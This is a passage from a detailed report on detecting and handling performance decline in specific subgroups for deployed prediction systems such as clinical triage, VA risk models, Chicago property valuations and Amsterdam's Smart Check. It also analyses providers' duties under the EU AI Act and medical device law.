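But the method can hide a real decline. Suppose the average rate is 85%, subgroups' true rates typically differ from it by three points, and the triage subgroup has fallen to 75%. A month's 25 cases have a sampling error of about seven points, so w is 0.15 and the adjusted estimate is 83.5%. The ten-point fall looks like a fall of 1.5 points. With 300 cases, w rises to 0.68 and the estimate drops to 78.2%, which is much closer to the true rate, but collecting that many cases takes a year.

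The result depends heavily on τ. If the provider had estimated τ at one point instead of three, based on earlier years when all groups behaved alike, even a full year of results at 75% would produce an estimate of 83.1%. The absence of past differences would count as evidence against a new one. A hierarchical model can be more accurate on average across 20 groups and still be wrong about the one group that has declined.

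Some versions limit this effect. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026) describes models that share less information when groups differ more, and others that cluster groups with similar results and share information only within each cluster. A small group with a new decline may still provide too little data to show that it no longer belongs with the others. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) lists borrowing information "without erasing rare groups" among the open questions.

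Showing raw and adjusted figures side by side and running alarms on the raw ones would both help. The provider could also pull each group's estimate towards that group's past instead of towards other groups, but a strong pull would again delay detecting a change. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) notes that the adjustment changes the uncertainty as well as the estimate. Whichever approach it chooses, the provider should therefore set out the method for both in advance.

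### How subgroup methods perform in tests

*A Synthetic Benchmark to Explore Limitations of Localized Drift Detections* (2024) added errors to subgroups of different sizes and found that common drift detection methods caught them only when the subgroup made up a large part of the data. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (Giobergia and de Alfaro, 2024) addresses this problem with a tool that compares every sufficiently common subgroup with a fixed reference period. The tool can check very many subgroups quickly, but it reports drift if any one subgroup crosses the threshold, and it leaves out groups that were rare in the training data.

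More recent studies have mostly applied CUSUM charts to subgroups, with mixed results. Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025) achieved the fastest detection, in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*. They tracked the sensitivity of a mammography model in batches of 1,000 images. After 100 batches, they added 30 percentage points to the share of images from a group on which the model did poorly. The chart detected the change after one batch for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women, with one false alarm, and after two batches for women aged 80 and over, with four false alarms.

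These delays are short because the change was sudden and very large. Only the mix of patients changed, while the model's sensitivity within each group stayed the same, so the test provides little evidence about detecting a slow decline within one group. The dataset could hardly have supported such a test for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander women, who accounted for only 67 of its 7,346 positive images.

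*KAISEN* tested its CUSUM chart on 48 simulated patient populations in which the gap in error rates between uninsured or publicly insured patients and privately insured ones widened halfway through. At the middle of three thresholds, the chart detected 40 of the 48 changes, after an average of 2.5 periods or about 3,000 patients, and raised 27 false alarms. The strictest threshold cut the false alarms to 11 but detected only 38 changes. The disadvantaged group made up about 30% of patients, six times the triage subgroup's share, so a real provider could expect longer detection delays for a small minority.

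The errors were also unevenly spread across the simulations' three random starting points. All 27 false alarms came from one, and seven of the eight missed changes came from another. A provider that adjusts its threshold at one hospital could therefore get constant false alarms at a second and no alarms at a third where the system is failing.

Small, lasting gaps are even harder to detect. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) ran CUSUM charts on 21 combinations of model and dataset, with 0.1 as the largest acceptable gap between groups. In nine combinations, the gap was above the limit almost from the start. The charts flagged five of the other 12, which took seven or eight steps from the start of the simulated decline, and never flagged the remaining seven. In one of those seven, the gap grew from 0.01 to about 0.13 but did not stay above the limit long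 enough for the chart to reach its threshold.

Dolin and colleagues described the detection of gradual decline in specific patient subgroups as an open problem in 2025, and these results do not suggest that anyone has solved it since. Reaching an answer can take longer with real data than in simulations. When *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) replayed the COMPAS records from Florida in chronological order, the first two years of records gave no verdict on whether the software treated Black and white defendants equally. The paper gives this delay little weight because courts use such tools for a long time, but a later alarm would not have helped the defendants assessed in those two years.

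## What long-term studies of deployed systems have found

Simulations can show how quickly a monitor would detect a decline, but not how often real systems decline or for which groups. Researchers need years of predictions, outcomes and group data from the same place to measure that. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which treats veterans across all 50 states, is one of the few organisations with all of these, and much of the best evidence comes from its records.

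### Surgical risk models over ten years

In *Emerging algorithmic bias* (2025), Davis, Dorn and colleagues used US Veterans Affairs records to study "fairness drift", their term for changes in the gaps between groups after a model's launch. They built three models to predict whether a patient would die, return to hospital unexpectedly or develop pneumonia within 30 days of surgery. The models followed the design of a risk calculator that American surgeons have used for over a decade. They trained the models on operations from 2013 and tested them every quarter from 2014 to 2023, comparing Black with White patients and women with men. The data covered 1,739,666 operations.

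Accuracy fell over the decade in all three models. In the pneumonia model, it fell faster for Black patients. In 2013 that model had been 1.3 percentage points more accurate for Black patients than for White patients, so a check at launch would have given no reason to worry about Black patients. Because only about 2% of operations led to pneumonia, the decline in accuracy mostly meant more false alarms.

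The pneumonia model's accuracy fell overall, and it fell most for Black patients. A hospital that tracked only overall accuracy would have detected the decline but not the difference by race. Tracking calibration by race would also have missed this difference, because the calibration gap between Black and White patients stayed roughly level until 2023. Results by sex also depended on the measure. The accuracy gap between men and women widened, while the calibration gap narrowed because calibration worsened for men and held steady for women.

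Even this national dataset was too small for some comparisons. Native American patients had about 290 operations a quarter, which at the average death rate would mean only about three deaths within 30 days, so the researchers left them out of the comparison by race. There were also too few deaths among women to measure sensitivity well. At the start, the mortality model's sensitivity for women could have been anywhere from 22.5 points below that for men to 21.5 points above it. The study is therefore much better evidence about false alarms than about missed cases, which matter most in triage.

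### What updating did to the gaps

Davis and colleagues also tested a version of each model with automatic updates. A detector monitored calibration across all patients, and when calibration worsened, the software could adjust the scores to fit recent cases. Over ten years it adjusted the mortality model twice, the pneumonia model four times and the readmission model six times.

The updates stabilised or restored overall calibration, but their effect on the gaps varied. For accuracy, the gap between women and men changed as follows:

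| Model | Without updates | With updates |
|---|---|---|
| Readmission | Widened | Returned to about its original size |
| Mortality | Widened | Widened less |
| Pneumonia | Widened | Widened about as much |

The updates also made the pneumonia model more accurate for both Black and White patients but did not close the gap that had opened between them. They improved its calibration more for men than for women, so the calibration gap between men and women, which had narrowed, widened again.

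Davis and colleagues think the likely reason is that men had ten times as many operations as women, since a correction fitted to everyone mostly fits the larger group. As an extreme example, suppose the scores are two points too low for men and correct for women. The average error is then about 1.8 points. Adding 1.8 points to every score improves overall calibration and leaves men's scores almost right, but it makes women's scores 1.8 points too high.

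Updating the readmission model restored its calibration and accuracy but lowered its sensitivity below the original 69%, whereas without updates its sensitivity rose over time. The drop was probably because readmissions had become rarer, so the updates lowered the scores and fewer patients reached the fixed threshold. A hospital that approved the updates based on calibration and accuracy would have missed a larger share of readmissions than in the first year. A provider therefore needs to check every group after an update, using the measure that matters for that system.

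### Rankings that hold while predictions get worse

Earlier studies of hospital models mostly examined whole populations. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* compared seven types of model that predicted kidney injury or death among patients admitted to VA hospitals. All seven continued to rank patients well by risk, but Davis and colleagues cite several studies, including their own, in which gradual changes made the predicted risks less reliable. In 2024, Kore and colleagues' experiments with chest X-rays showed that small samples can easily hide changes in a model's inputs. Newer studies have followed larger populations for longer and again found stable rankings but worsening predictions.

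Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025), in *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, studied the Care Assessment Needs score, which the VA uses to estimate a veteran's risk of hospitalization or death within 90 days. They recalculated the score for every December from 2016 to 2020, producing 27.8 million scores for 7.2 million veterans. Among the 10% with the highest scores, positive predictive value fell from 18.3% to 14.3%. Accuracy and AUC stayed stable, so a provider that tracked only those two measures would have missed the change.

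Positive predictive value fell mainly because hospital admissions and deaths became less common, not because the model had become much worse at finding people at risk. The share of all veterans who went into hospital or died within 90 days dropped from 3.8% to 3.0% over the period, but the study still counted the top 10% of veterans as high-risk every year. The study's yearly counts imply that sensitivity fell only slightly, from 48.4% to 47.8%. If it had not changed at all, positive predictive value would still have fallen to about 14.4%.

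The change still had consequences for VA offices, which track the share of high-risk veterans who receive a palliative care visit. Kolla and colleagues calculated an adapted version of this indicator, which stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020. Over the same period, the share of visited veterans who had neither been hospitalized nor died within 90 days rose from 61% to 69%. The indicator would have looked steady to a manager even though the group it described was changing.

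Most of the change came with the COVID-19 pandemic. Kolla and colleagues found no notable drift in the scores from 2016 to 2018, but this is limited evidence that slow decline is rare. The VA introduced this version of the tool only in January 2019, so the scores for those earlier years were reconstructed from old records. The main results also treat all veterans as one population, and the researchers suggest that minority subgroups could see more gradual drift.

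Staff are more likely to notice a sudden change than a gradual one. Davis and colleagues describe a sepsis model that was temporarily shut down because its alerts rose by 43% early in the pandemic. *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* describes a change that nobody would have noticed from daily use. The researchers trained a model of severe tooth loss on American survey data from 2016 and tested it on data up to 2024, covering about 2.2 million people in all. AUC fell from 0.864 to 0.850, but calibration changed, and there were signs that income and smoking predicted tooth loss slightly differently than before. Because this was a research model, the result shows only what could happen in a deployed system.

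### Fixed values in a moving housing market

A gap between groups can also shrink without anyone changing the system. *Fairness Drift* (Liu, 2026) studied property tax valuations in Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago and revalues homes every three years. The county had long valued cheap homes at a higher share of their sale price than expensive ones, so owners of cheap homes paid too much tax.

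In the southern suburbs in 2017, when one home sold for half as much as another in the same township, its ratio of assessed value to sale price was about 38% higher. That difference fell to about 30% before the next revaluation, although the county had not changed any assessed values. Prices had risen fastest in the cheapest neighbourhoods, so the old values there had become a smaller share of sale prices.

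The county introduced a machine-learning model in Chicago in 2021. Liu's main analysis of its effect used 176,567 sales from 2018 to 2022. The difference for a half-price home fell from about 35% to about 16%. The link between high valuations and the share of Black and Hispanic residents in a neighbourhood also seemed to weaken. The evidence is reasonably strong but not conclusive, partly because the county has only three districts to compare. Liu's preferred test gives a p-value of 0.03 or 0.08, depending on whether the analysis includes race.

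The same system was introduced in the southern suburbs in 2023 and had almost no effect on the gap. Rising prices had already narrowed it. Prices then stalled in the neighbourhoods where they had been rising fastest, just as the new valuations took effect, so homes there were overvalued. An audit of either area alone would have been misleading, because the model appeared to make valuations much fairer in Chicago but not in the southern suburbs.

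Annex III of the AI Act does not list property valuation, but credit scores and insurance prices can also stay fixed while the people or things they describe change. Liu points out that Article 72 does not say what should trigger a review, and recommends timing audits by market movements. Cook County receives sale prices continuously, so a quarterly comparison of cheap and expensive homes would have shown the change, while a review triggered only by changes to the software would have missed it. For the triage system, a similar trigger might be a rise in prescriptions of the heart medicine in one group.

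### Hiring, credit and prisons

Outside health care, few studies have followed the same system for years. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) is an independent audit of a partly automated hiring system at a public employment agency, based on five years of real decisions. It compares groups, including those defined by combinations of characteristics, at each stage of recruitment and finds that fairness changed over time. Possible causes in such a system include changes in the candidate pool or labour market, new software features and new habits among the staff who select candidates. A provider that monitored only the automated stage could miss changes that begin with the staff.

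The evidence on credit is weaker. In *Fair and Explainable Credit-Scoring under Concept Drift* (2025), the gap in sensitivity between racial groups varied from about one to eight percentage points across test years. It changed most in 2020 and 2021, but the recession conditions in those years were simulated. The result shows that an unchanged model can treat groups differently as the economy changes, but not how often this happens at a real bank.

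Public bodies can repeatedly publish results by group. The US Department of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024) is the fourth check of PATTERN, which estimates whether federal prisoners will reoffend. Department of Justice reports on version 1.3 of the tool found that it predicted reoffending well in all five racial and ethnic groups they analysed, but that its predictions did not work the same way for every group. The department adopted that version in April 2022 after rebuilding the tool, so anyone looking for a slow trend would have to treat the years before and after the change as two separate, short series.

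### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam provides the most detailed public account of a European system that changed between testing and use. In 2019, the city began to design Smart Check, software to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank statements or visit applicants' homes, and an investigation can delay payments. More than half of the city's investigations found no wrongdoing. Officials hoped the software would send fewer people to investigators and find more real errors among them.

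Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit newsroom, obtained Amsterdam's welfare model and spent eight months testing it. It published its findings with two partners in *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which appears on the Pulitzer Center's website. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city trained it on about 3,400 past investigations. The city measured fairness by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

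The first tests used applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. However, a larger share of the flags on Dutch applicants were wrong (40%, compared with 33% for non-Dutch applicants). The city also tested its caseworkers, which few organisations do before replacing people with software, and found that they had the opposite bias to the model.

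To correct the model, the city retrained it with less weight on non-Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and more weight on those whose applications had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. In tests, this removed most of the difference by nationality. It did not remove the bias against men, and Lighthouse Reports found that it widened a gap the city had not examined, between parents and other applicants.

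The city then described the system in a public register. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry states that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics, and promises close monitoring during the pilot. In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model. The direction of the bias at each stage was:

| Stage | More likely to be wrongly flagged |
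|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Women and Dutch nationals |
| Original model, in tests | Men and non-Dutch nationals |
| Corrected model, in tests | Men; little difference by nationality |
| Corrected model, in the live pilot | Women and Dutch nationals |

In the pilot, women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The model also referred more people for investigation than the old process had, and it was no better at identifying applications that warranted investigation.

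The sources disagree about the pilot's dates and design. The Algorithm Register gives April to July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports gives June to August. The story on the Pulitzer Center's site describes a caseworker reviewing each application alongside the model, but according to Lighthouse Reports the model fully replaced the old process, so the city could no longer compare the two. The second disagreement matters because only a parallel review could show whether caseworkers would have had the same bias with the same applicants.

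Nobody has fully explained the reversal. Lighthouse Reports suggests that the threshold was too low, because more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged about 7% of the wider population. That could explain why the model flagged too many people, but not why it flagged different people. Chance may also have contributed. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants, a gap of at least 22% between women and men, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in ten. If it wrongly flagged 25%, a gap that large would arise about one time in fifty.

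The project's manager wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model, but in November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said it would have been hard to justify continuing with an algorithm that showed such bias. The city estimates that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to relying on caseworkers, although its own analysis had found them biased against women and Dutch nationals.

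Smart Check shows that monitoring can work when an organisation chooses a measure in advance, knows which group each person belongs to and checks the results. It is not evidence of a slow decline, because the bias changed between the tests and a pilot of a few months, far too short a period to reveal a trend. The city's measure was easy to calculate because it required outcomes only for people the model flagged, but for the same reason it could not have shown whether the model was overlooking more errors in one group.

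### What incident databases record

Regulators also learn about faulty products from incident reports. In the United States, medical device manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 for a set of 823 AI devices. Two products, a system for identifying microbes and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of the reports. These counts are not enough to judge which devices were least safe, because the database does not show how often people use each device, and the makers of these two products may be more careful about reporting.

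None of the reports gave the location of the event, 73% did not show whether the reporter was a health professional, and about a third had no date. An analyst could not use such reports to test whether a device's performance had declined at one hospital or over a particular period. About 91% of the reports described malfunctions. Only two described deaths, and neither linked the death to the device.

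Better forms would not solve the main problem, which is that a single wrong output may be an expected error, as with missed cases in triage. In an example from Babic and colleagues, a device gives each of 100 patients an 80% chance of having a disease, but only 30 of them have it. No single patient's report would show that the scores are wrong, or that a device has a higher error rate in one ethnic group. Doctors who find a tool unhelpful may also ignore it, which leaves nothing to report.

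Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, used safety notices from 18 European countries as well as MAUDE reports. Of 903 AI devices authorised in the United States by August 2024, 826 appeared in neither source. Those 826 included 22 of the 43 devices that were later recalled, so the absence of reports is poor evidence that a device is safe. Devices with reports or notices were recalled more often, but this is partly circular, because manufacturers use the European notices to announce corrective action.

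Half of the recalls came within about 15 months of authorisation, and the most common type of problem reported for recalled devices concerned how people used them. Neither finding points to slow decline, but incident reports would rarely detect it. Babic and colleagues therefore propose that manufacturers also report every quarter on changes in performance and conditions of use, and that regulators ask for results by demographic group.

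### Who measures and who publishes

The published studies do not reliably show how common subgroup decline is. Most of the long-term evidence comes from health records, and the two largest studies of clinical models used the same American health system, in which over 90% of patients are men. Researchers also worked with complete records years later, whereas a provider has to decide before all the outcomes are known. Davis and colleagues tested many combinations of model, measure and group without correcting for the number of tests, although they used a stricter threshold than usual. *KAISEN* notes that most audits still examine a model at a single point in time.

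An organisation that never compares groups cannot report that its system has declined for one of them. The city of Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare-fraud model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency CNAF said that it had never audited its model for bias. Organisations that do compare groups may publish only good results. *Applied and Filtered* cites research from 2024 in which only 5% of employers subject to an audit requirement had posted their reports publicly. Of the published audits, 96% reported passing results. The high pass rate could arise because most hiring tools are fair or because employers withhold bad results.

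A European version of the surgical study would be harder, because the VA routinely records race and many European organisations do not. Amsterdam partly solved this problem for Smart Check. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records with Lighthouse Reports, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and returned only totals for each group. This took a lot of time and required the journalists to trust the city's figures. The city also could not fully reproduce its earlier results, even though the project was only a few years old.

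## What happens legally once a decline is found

Suppose the triage provider has combined data from enough hospitals to be confident that sensitivity for speakers of the minority language has fallen by ten points, to 75%. The AI Act sets no numerical threshold at which a decline becomes unlawful or must be reported. The provider must decide separately whether the system still meets the Act's requirements, whether it poses an unacceptable risk and whether it has caused a serious incident.

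### Deciding whether the system still complies

Article 20 applies when a provider considers, or has "reason to consider", that its system does not conform to the Act (consolidated text, European Commission, *Article 20*). A provider that holds subgroup figures and chooses not to look at them would probably have such a reason, but this is less clear for a provider that never collected them.

The closest thing to a threshold is the performance stated in the provider's own technical documentation. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), which concerns incident reports, counts a failure to maintain that performance as a malfunction. If the triage documentation states a sensitivity of 85% for minority-language speakers, a fall to 75% is a malfunction. If it states only an overall figure, the provider could call the half-point fall negligible. If it states a sensitivity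 of at least 70% for every group, the system still performs as stated at 75%.

The provider could also change the figure in the documentation to 75%. The instructions would then be accurate, and hospitals would know to check these patients more carefully. But Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of accuracy and consistent performance throughout the system's life, and new instructions would not show that the system meets either requirement. An authority could reasonably ask why a level that was achievable two years ago is no longer necessary.

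### Correcting, withdrawing or recalling the system

A provider with reason to think its system does not comply must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, "as appropriate". Withdrawal stops further supply, while a recall takes systems out of use at hospitals that already have them. A recall would protect the subgroup from false reassurance, but like suspending use, it would also deprive everyone else of a system that still works for them. Correcting the system is therefore usually better if the provider can do it quickly.

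The provider must also inform its distributors and, where applicable, the deployers. This may help patients before a new model is ready. If hospitals know that the system misses people on the heart medicine, nurses can reassess unflagged patients who take it.

Article 20 requires the provider to inform the market surveillance authority only if the system "presents a risk", meaning a danger beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for its purpose. The provider must then also investigate the causes immediately, together with any deployer that reported the problem. Nurses told to expect 85% may rely on the system too much, and each hospital now has 30 more patients a year who deteriorate without a flag. A provider could argue that 75% is still acceptable because nurses working without the system would miss even more patients, but the case for notifying the authority is much stronger where a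 missed patient can die. However, the provider makes the first assessment itself, and if it decides that there is no such risk, Article 20 does not require it to tell the authority about the decline.

If an authority has sufficient reason to suspect a risk, it must evaluate the system itself and pay particular attention to risks to vulnerable groups, according to the European Commission's *Article 79* page. If it finds that the system does not comply, it orders the provider to correct, withdraw or recall it within at most 15 working days. The provider could test a retrained model on stored records in that time. But with the same error rates as before, confirming on new patients that sensitivity had risen from 75% to 85% would require about 130 true cases, which would take more than five months to collect at one hospital.

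If the provider does not take adequate action in time, the authority must restrict or prohibit the system on its national market, withdraw it or recall it. The measure counts as justified if neither the Commission nor another member state objects within three months. The provider must correct every affected system it has supplied in the EU, so evidence from hospitals in one country can lead to corrections that protect patients in another.

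Even if a high-risk system complies with the Act, an authority can require measures under Article 82 if the system still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. An authority could use this power when sensitivity has declined for a subgroup but the provider never promised a particular level for that subgroup.

### Whether a repair requires a new assessment

Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements before sale. The change must also affect the system's compliance with those requirements or alter its intended purpose. Article 43(4), as reproduced in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, requires a new conformity assessment for a substantially modified system, even if only the current deployer will use it.

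The definition covers changes to the system, not to the world around it. A ten-point fall caused by new prescribing habits therefore does not trigger a new assessment, but the repair might:

| Repair | Is it a substantial modification? |
|---|---|
| A hospital lowers its threshold within a range the instructions allow | Probably not |
| The provider raises scores for patients on the heart medicine, using a method planned in the initial assessment | Probably not |
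| The provider makes the same correction without having planned it | Disputable |
| The provider retrains the model with new inputs and had not planned to | Probably |

The third case depends on what it means to "affect" compliance. A correction that restores sensitivity to 85% arguably improves compliance, and it would be odd to treat a repair like a new product. But the preamble to the Act sets a lower bar. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page refers to a change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. A correction to the model could easily qualify, since updates do not always help every group equally, as the surgical risk models showed.

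A new assessment may also be less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the provider carries it out itself for most Annex III systems, including emergency triage. The provider has to recheck its quality management system, documentation and design, which takes work but does not involve an outside body. Repairing a medical device that needs an outside body's approval could take much longer.

A provider can avoid most of this uncertainty by planning for retraining before the first sale. Article 43(4) expressly exempts pre-determined changes to systems that continue to learn in use, if the technical documentation describes them. The triage model does not learn in use, but the definition in Article 3(23) also excludes planned changes to other systems. A plan that allowed any retraining that improved overall accuracy would be too broad, because the provider could then release a model that was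 better on average but worse for the subgroup without assessing it again. Setting a minimum sensitivity for each group would prevent this.

### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49), an incident or malfunction is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of these harms:

- death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
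- a breach of obligations under EU law intended to protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The European Commission's draft lists both "misclassifications" and "significant drops in accuracy" as examples of incidents or malfunctions, so a decline can qualify in principle. The draft sets no minimum size for the drop. Accuracy in the strict sense would also be a poor measure for triage, because it barely changes when the system misses more of the subgroup's cases. Serious harm to health includes an illness that puts someone in hospital or prolongs their stay, so it covers many cases in which patients deteriorate after the system fails to flag them.

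The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. *Article 73* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets a general limit of 15 days after the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and 2 days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. A widespread infringement is broadly a breach that harms people's collective interests in several member states. The provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later.

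These deadlines suit a sudden failure better than a slow decline. A CUSUM chart might take four months to raise an alarm, and the provider might need several more to check whether the decline is real. Article 73 does not specify whether the provider becomes "aware" when the alarm goes off or only when it has confirmed the decline. Submitting an incomplete first report would be safer after a strong alarm, but a provider that reported every alarm from 20 subgroup charts would send the authority many false alarms.

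After reporting, the provider must investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before it alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft gives software updates, overwritten training data and modified logs as examples. The triage provider should therefore save the old model and notify the authority before it installs a retrained one. It may also need to ask the authority whether to keep its data on ethnic origin. Article 4a requires it to delete sensitive data once it has corrected the bias, but investigators may need the same data to find the cause.

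The Commission should have issued final guidance by 2 August 2025. It published a draft that September and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins' *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents* expected the final version to apply from August 2026. But *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, a page from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, takes account of the Digital Omnibus and still describes the guidance as a draft. There is no sign of a final version as of early December 2026. The bank gives December 2027 and August 2028 as the starting dates for incident reporting. Article 73 is in the same chapter as Article 72, so the doubts about when monitoring becomes compulsory also apply to incident reporting.

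### A decline without an identified victim

The triage provider knows that the decline has harmed people, but it may not be able to say whom. At one hospital, the system used to miss 45 of the subgroup's 300 true cases a year and now misses 75. Any particular missed patient might have been missed anyway. If nothing else distinguishes these patients, the chance that the decline accounts for a given miss is:

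(75 − 45) ÷ 75 = 40%

The draft treats a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not, or probably would not, have occurred without it. If the malfunction is the decline, no individual case at this hospital passes that test, even assuming treatment would have helped, because the chance that the decline caused a given miss is only 40%. That chance would exceed 50% only if misses more than doubled, which would mean a sensitivity below 70%. Article 73 itself requires only a "reasonable likelihood" of a link, which 40% might satisfy. For a death, the duty to report begins as soon as the provider suspects a causal relationship.

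A provider could instead treat each misclassification as the malfunction. In one of the draft's examples of indirect harm, a system wrongly classifies a patient as low-risk, and a doctor therefore overlooks a condition that would otherwise have been easy to identify. On this reading, individual missed cases could be reportable without proof of a decline. But an authority that received a report on every missed case, including the 75 or so expected each month, would struggle to recognise the two or three that the decline had added.

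Discrimination law provides the better argument for reporting the decline itself. EU Directive 2000/43, which covers health care, prohibits indirect discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin. This occurs when an apparently neutral practice would put people of a particular origin at a particular disadvantage, unless the practice has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. Using the same triage model for everyone is a neutral practice, and a miss rate of 25% instead of 15% is a disadvantage. The definition concerns a practice's effect on a group, so the provider would not have to identify the patients the decline had harmed. In the 2008 *Feryn* case, about an employer who had said publicly that he would not hire immigrants, the EU's Court of Justice held that direct discrimination does not require an identifiable victim either.

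Several of the European Commission's examples of reportable breaches also describe patterns rather than individual cases. Two examples, neither with a named victim, are a biometric system that frequently misidentifies people of a different ethnic background and a lending model that uses postcodes and systematically rejects applicants from mainly minority neighbourhoods.

There are good arguments against treating the decline as reportable. The draft interprets the rights category narrowly and would require reports only of breaches that significantly interfere with fundamental rights "on a large scale". Thirty additional missed patients a year at one hospital might not meet that threshold, although the same decline at 100 hospitals would affect 3,000. The hospital could also argue that the practice is justified because fast triage saves lives, but that defence becomes weaker once the provider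 has a corrected model and the old one is no longer necessary. Article 73 also makes the software company responsible for the report, even though it is not well placed to decide whether a hospital has broken discrimination law.

The outcome also depends on which subgroup is affected. Language is not itself a protected characteristic under the directive, so someone would have to show that the decline mainly affects people of a particular ethnic origin. If the subgroup were people with a chronic illness, the directive would not apply, and the EU directive that protects disabled people covers only employment. The provider might then have to rely on harm to health, and therefore on the 40% calculation.

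A widespread decline that clearly follows ethnic origin probably qualifies as a serious incident, although a provider could defend not reporting it until a court or the final guidance settles the question. The Act's definition does not contain the words "on a large scale", and non-binding guidance cannot add a condition to it, so an authority could rely on the Act's wording to seek reports of smaller declines.

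### What medical device law adds

Medical device law has a reporting duty designed for this kind of evidence. Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation of 2017 requires manufacturers to report a statistically significant increase in the frequency or severity of incidents that are not serious, if the increase could significantly change the balance of benefit and risk and creates a risk that the benefits may not justify. The manufacturer compares the number of incidents over a set period with the number it expected, so a trend can require a report even if no single incident would. As the European Commission notes in its draft, device law also counts any "deterioration" in a device's performance as an incident, a word that the AI Act's definition of a serious incident does not contain.

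The companion regulation on laboratory tests fits the triage example even better, because its Article 83 also requires a report if expected wrong results increase significantly compared with the device's stated performance. If the AI Act had a similar rule, a provider that had stated a sensitivity of 85% for a group would have to report a significant rise in that group's missed cases, without having to trace harm to any one patient.

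Manufacturers of all but the lowest-risk devices must also write periodic safety update reports, which summarise what they have learned from monitoring and any action they have taken. For the two highest classes, they must update the report at least once a year. Here is how the rules would apply to the triage system:

| Event | Triage system outside device law | Triage system that is a medical device |
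|---|---|---|
| Significant rise in non-serious incidents | No specific duty to report | Trend report, if it affects benefit and risk as described |
| Regular review of monitoring results | Provider documents it | Periodic safety report, depending on the device's class |
| Death or serious harm to health | Report under the AI Act | Report under device law |
| Breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | Report under the AI Act | Report under the AI Act |

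The AI Act has no close equivalent of Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation. It requires providers to analyse performance, but a provider need not report a significant trend to an authority if it concludes that the system still complies and presents no unacceptable risk. The Act also imposes no general duty to produce periodic safety reports for an authority.

Even a device manufacturer could miss the decline in the subgroup, because it chooses the method and observation period for trend reports in its surveillance plan. If it counts missed cases across all patients instead of by subgroup, it could take years rather than months to recognise the decline. Article 88 of the Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to report trends but does not specify which groups to compare.

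A manufacturer whose medical device is also a high-risk AI system has to follow both the AI Act and the EU's medical device rules. MDCG 2025-6, official guidance from June 2025 by the EU's Medical Device Coordination Group and the AI Board, treats the two as complementary. A manufacturer can combine its monitoring under both, and could then use the trend analysis from the device rules to check whether the system meets the AI Act's requirements on bias. The guidance cannot extend trend reporting to AI systems that are not medical devices.

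It also predates the Commission's new power to limit AI Act duties for products covered by other laws that protect people at least as well. The European Parliament and Council extended that power to Article 20 on corrective action, but not to Article 72 on monitoring or Article 73 on incidents.

### Who can see the monitoring data

Market surveillance authorities can require a provider to hand over documents and data on its system's compliance, so they can ask for subgroup results that the provider has never published. Patients have much weaker rights. Under the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement can complain to the authority, and people affected by certain decisions can ask the deployer to explain the system's role. An explanation of one patient's score would not show that the system misses a quarter of the cases in that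 patient's group.

Equality bodies, the public institutions that promote equal treatment and help victims of discrimination, could make better use of figures broken down by group. The original Article 77, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 77*, let national bodies that enforce fundamental rights request documentation on Annex III systems, as long as they informed the market surveillance authority. Under the amended article, they make their requests through that authority, which must obtain the material from the provider or deployer where necessary and without undue delay.

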